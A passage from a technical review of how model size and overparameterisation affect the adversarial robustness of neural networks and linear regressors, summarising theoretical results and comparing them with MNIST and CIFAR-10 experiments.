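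They checked both predictions on MNIST at 11 widths from 16 to 16,384. Under lazy training, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased, at each of five depths from 2 to 10. In two-layer networks with tiny starting weights, sensitivity was much lower and fell steadily as width increased. These tests support the shape of the bounds, but they measured the response to noise rather than accuracy under attack.

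### Adversarial training with random features

More parameters can also do harm. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies a two-layer ReLU network with fixed random first-layer weights. Adversarial training adjusts only the N output weights, using n examples with d Gaussian input values each. N, n and d grow in proportion to each other. The target is β·x plus noise, where β has length 1, and the loss is the squared error.

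Their proof uses near-linearity again. An l2 attack of size ε switches few units, so the largest error that an attacker can cause is close to

|y − f(x)| + ε · ‖∇f(x)‖.

They then show that the gradient has almost the same length at nearly every training input. Adversarial training therefore behaves like an ordinary fit in which one shared quantity, the gradient length, adds to every error. This reduces the problem to five scalar variables and gives an exact limit for the error on new attacked inputs.

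Test error is lowest with infinitely many features when there is no attack, but under attack the best number of features, N, is often finite. With three examples per input dimension (n/d = 3) and noiseless labels, the error under attacks of size up to 0.5 is lowest at some N above n, and adding more features increases it. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input dimension, the error rose with N/n over the whole range.

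At ε = 1 or more, a trained model of any size does worse than one that always predicts zero. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because moving x by 1 along β changes the true target by 1, as much as it typically varies between inputs. With no noise, even the true rule has a mean squared error of 1 under attack at ε = 1, the same as always predicting zero.

Hassani and Javanmard see no conflict between their result and the law of robustness, because a smaller model can avoid the law's bound by leaving some training error. This may be the better trade-off when the model is under attack.

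### Linear models and the norm of the attack

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found that extra parameters can help against one attack and harm against another. For a linear model with weights β̂, the worst squared error under an attack of size δ is exactly

(|y − β̂·x| + δ‖β̂‖)².

‖β̂‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights for an l2 attack and their l1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, for an l-infinity attack. This follows from Hölder's inequality and is the linear case of the argument behind FGSM.

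They considered the smallest weights, in l2 norm, that fit n training examples exactly. With F independent features of variance 1 and F > n,

‖β̂‖₂² ≈ r²·n/F + σ²/(F/n − 1),

where r is the length of the true weights and σ² is the noise. The l2 norm therefore falls as features are added. The l1 norm hardly falls, because it is about 0.8·√F times as large as the l2 norm. Ribeiro and Schön estimated the factor of 0.8 from experiments and left part of the argument as a conjecture.

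The table gives the values of these formulas for n = 100 and r = σ = 1. In the last two columns, the inputs are divided by √F so that their length stays constant as F grows, and the weights are multiplied by √F to compensate.

| Features F | l2 norm | l1 norm | l2 norm, fixed input length | l1 norm, fixed input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 14 | 17 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 12 | 15 | 370 |
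| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11 | 14 | 1,100 |

Without rescaling, extra features protect against l2 attacks but do little against l-infinity attacks. When inputs are rescaled to a fixed l2 norm, extra features make l-infinity attacks much more damaging, partly because the attack budget stays the same while the typical feature shrinks. At 10,000 features, a typical feature has a size of 0.01, so a budget of 0.1 is ten times as large.

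In another example, the features were noisy views of 20 hidden factors, so a new feature repeated old information. As features were added in the over-parameterised range, the clean error and the error under l2 attack kept falling, but the error under l-infinity attack kept rising.

### Attacks that preserve the true answer

These regression results count an error even if the attack has changed the true answer. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) distinguish such attacks from consistent ones, which change the model's prediction but leave the true rule's score unchanged.

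If the true rule is linear with weights w*, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w*. An l2 attacker can then use only the part of the model's weights that is perpendicular to w*, written ŵ_⊥, and succeeds if

ε · ‖ŵ_⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

If the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w* is 0.9, ŵ_⊥ is 44% as long as ŵ, so a consistent attack has to be about 2.3 times as long as an unrestricted one. Over-parameterisation can change this result by altering the direction of the weights as well as their size.

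Vilucchio and colleagues compare the usual robust error with two errors that count only consistent attacks. One of these two errors also leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong. They conclude that the effect of over-parameterisation depends on which error is used and on the regime, and that a trend in the consistent errors can reverse when the number of parameters is extremely large. More parameters can improve overall robustness while making some inputs more vulnerable.

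### The nearest experiments

The setting of the random-network theorems is closest to that of the MNIST perceptrons of Gupta and colleagues, since both use fully connected ReLU networks and l2 attacks. The predicted distance of about 0.33, on pixels from 0 to 1, lies within the range of perturbation sizes that Gupta and colleagues tested. However, their wide networks were more robust than their narrow ones. The theorems neither predict this result nor rule it out, because they do not cover training.

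Khromov and Singh's Lipschitz estimates on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell with increasing width, like Zhu and colleagues' bound. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the estimates peak near the interpolation threshold, which depends on the number of training images, whereas the bound's peak depends on depth and not on the number of training images.

Hassani and Javanmard's result best matches Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the widest of which was less robust on test images than a narrower one. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the training loss under attack. Ding and colleagues' long training is closer to that setting than the early stopping Gowal and colleagues used when they found that width helped. The match is still loose, because Ding and colleagues trained every layer of a deep classifier against l-infinity attacks.

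The linear models of Ribeiro and Schön don't match any of the width experiments, because each new parameter in those models is a new input value, while widening a hidden layer leaves the number of pixels unchanged. Gupta and colleagues reported that width helped under both l2 and l-infinity attacks, so their results show no split between the norms. Galloway and colleagues' test with enlarged MNIST digits is a closer match, because it adds inputs that mostly repeat existing information. Without batch normalisation, accuracy under the same l-infinity attack was 13.5 points lower on the enlarged digits than on the original ones, although the hidden layers also grew.

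The nearest evidence on consistent attacks comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who judged that more than a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network were invalid. They checked only one network. Repeating the check at several widths would show whether extra width mainly prevents errors on images that people can still recognise.
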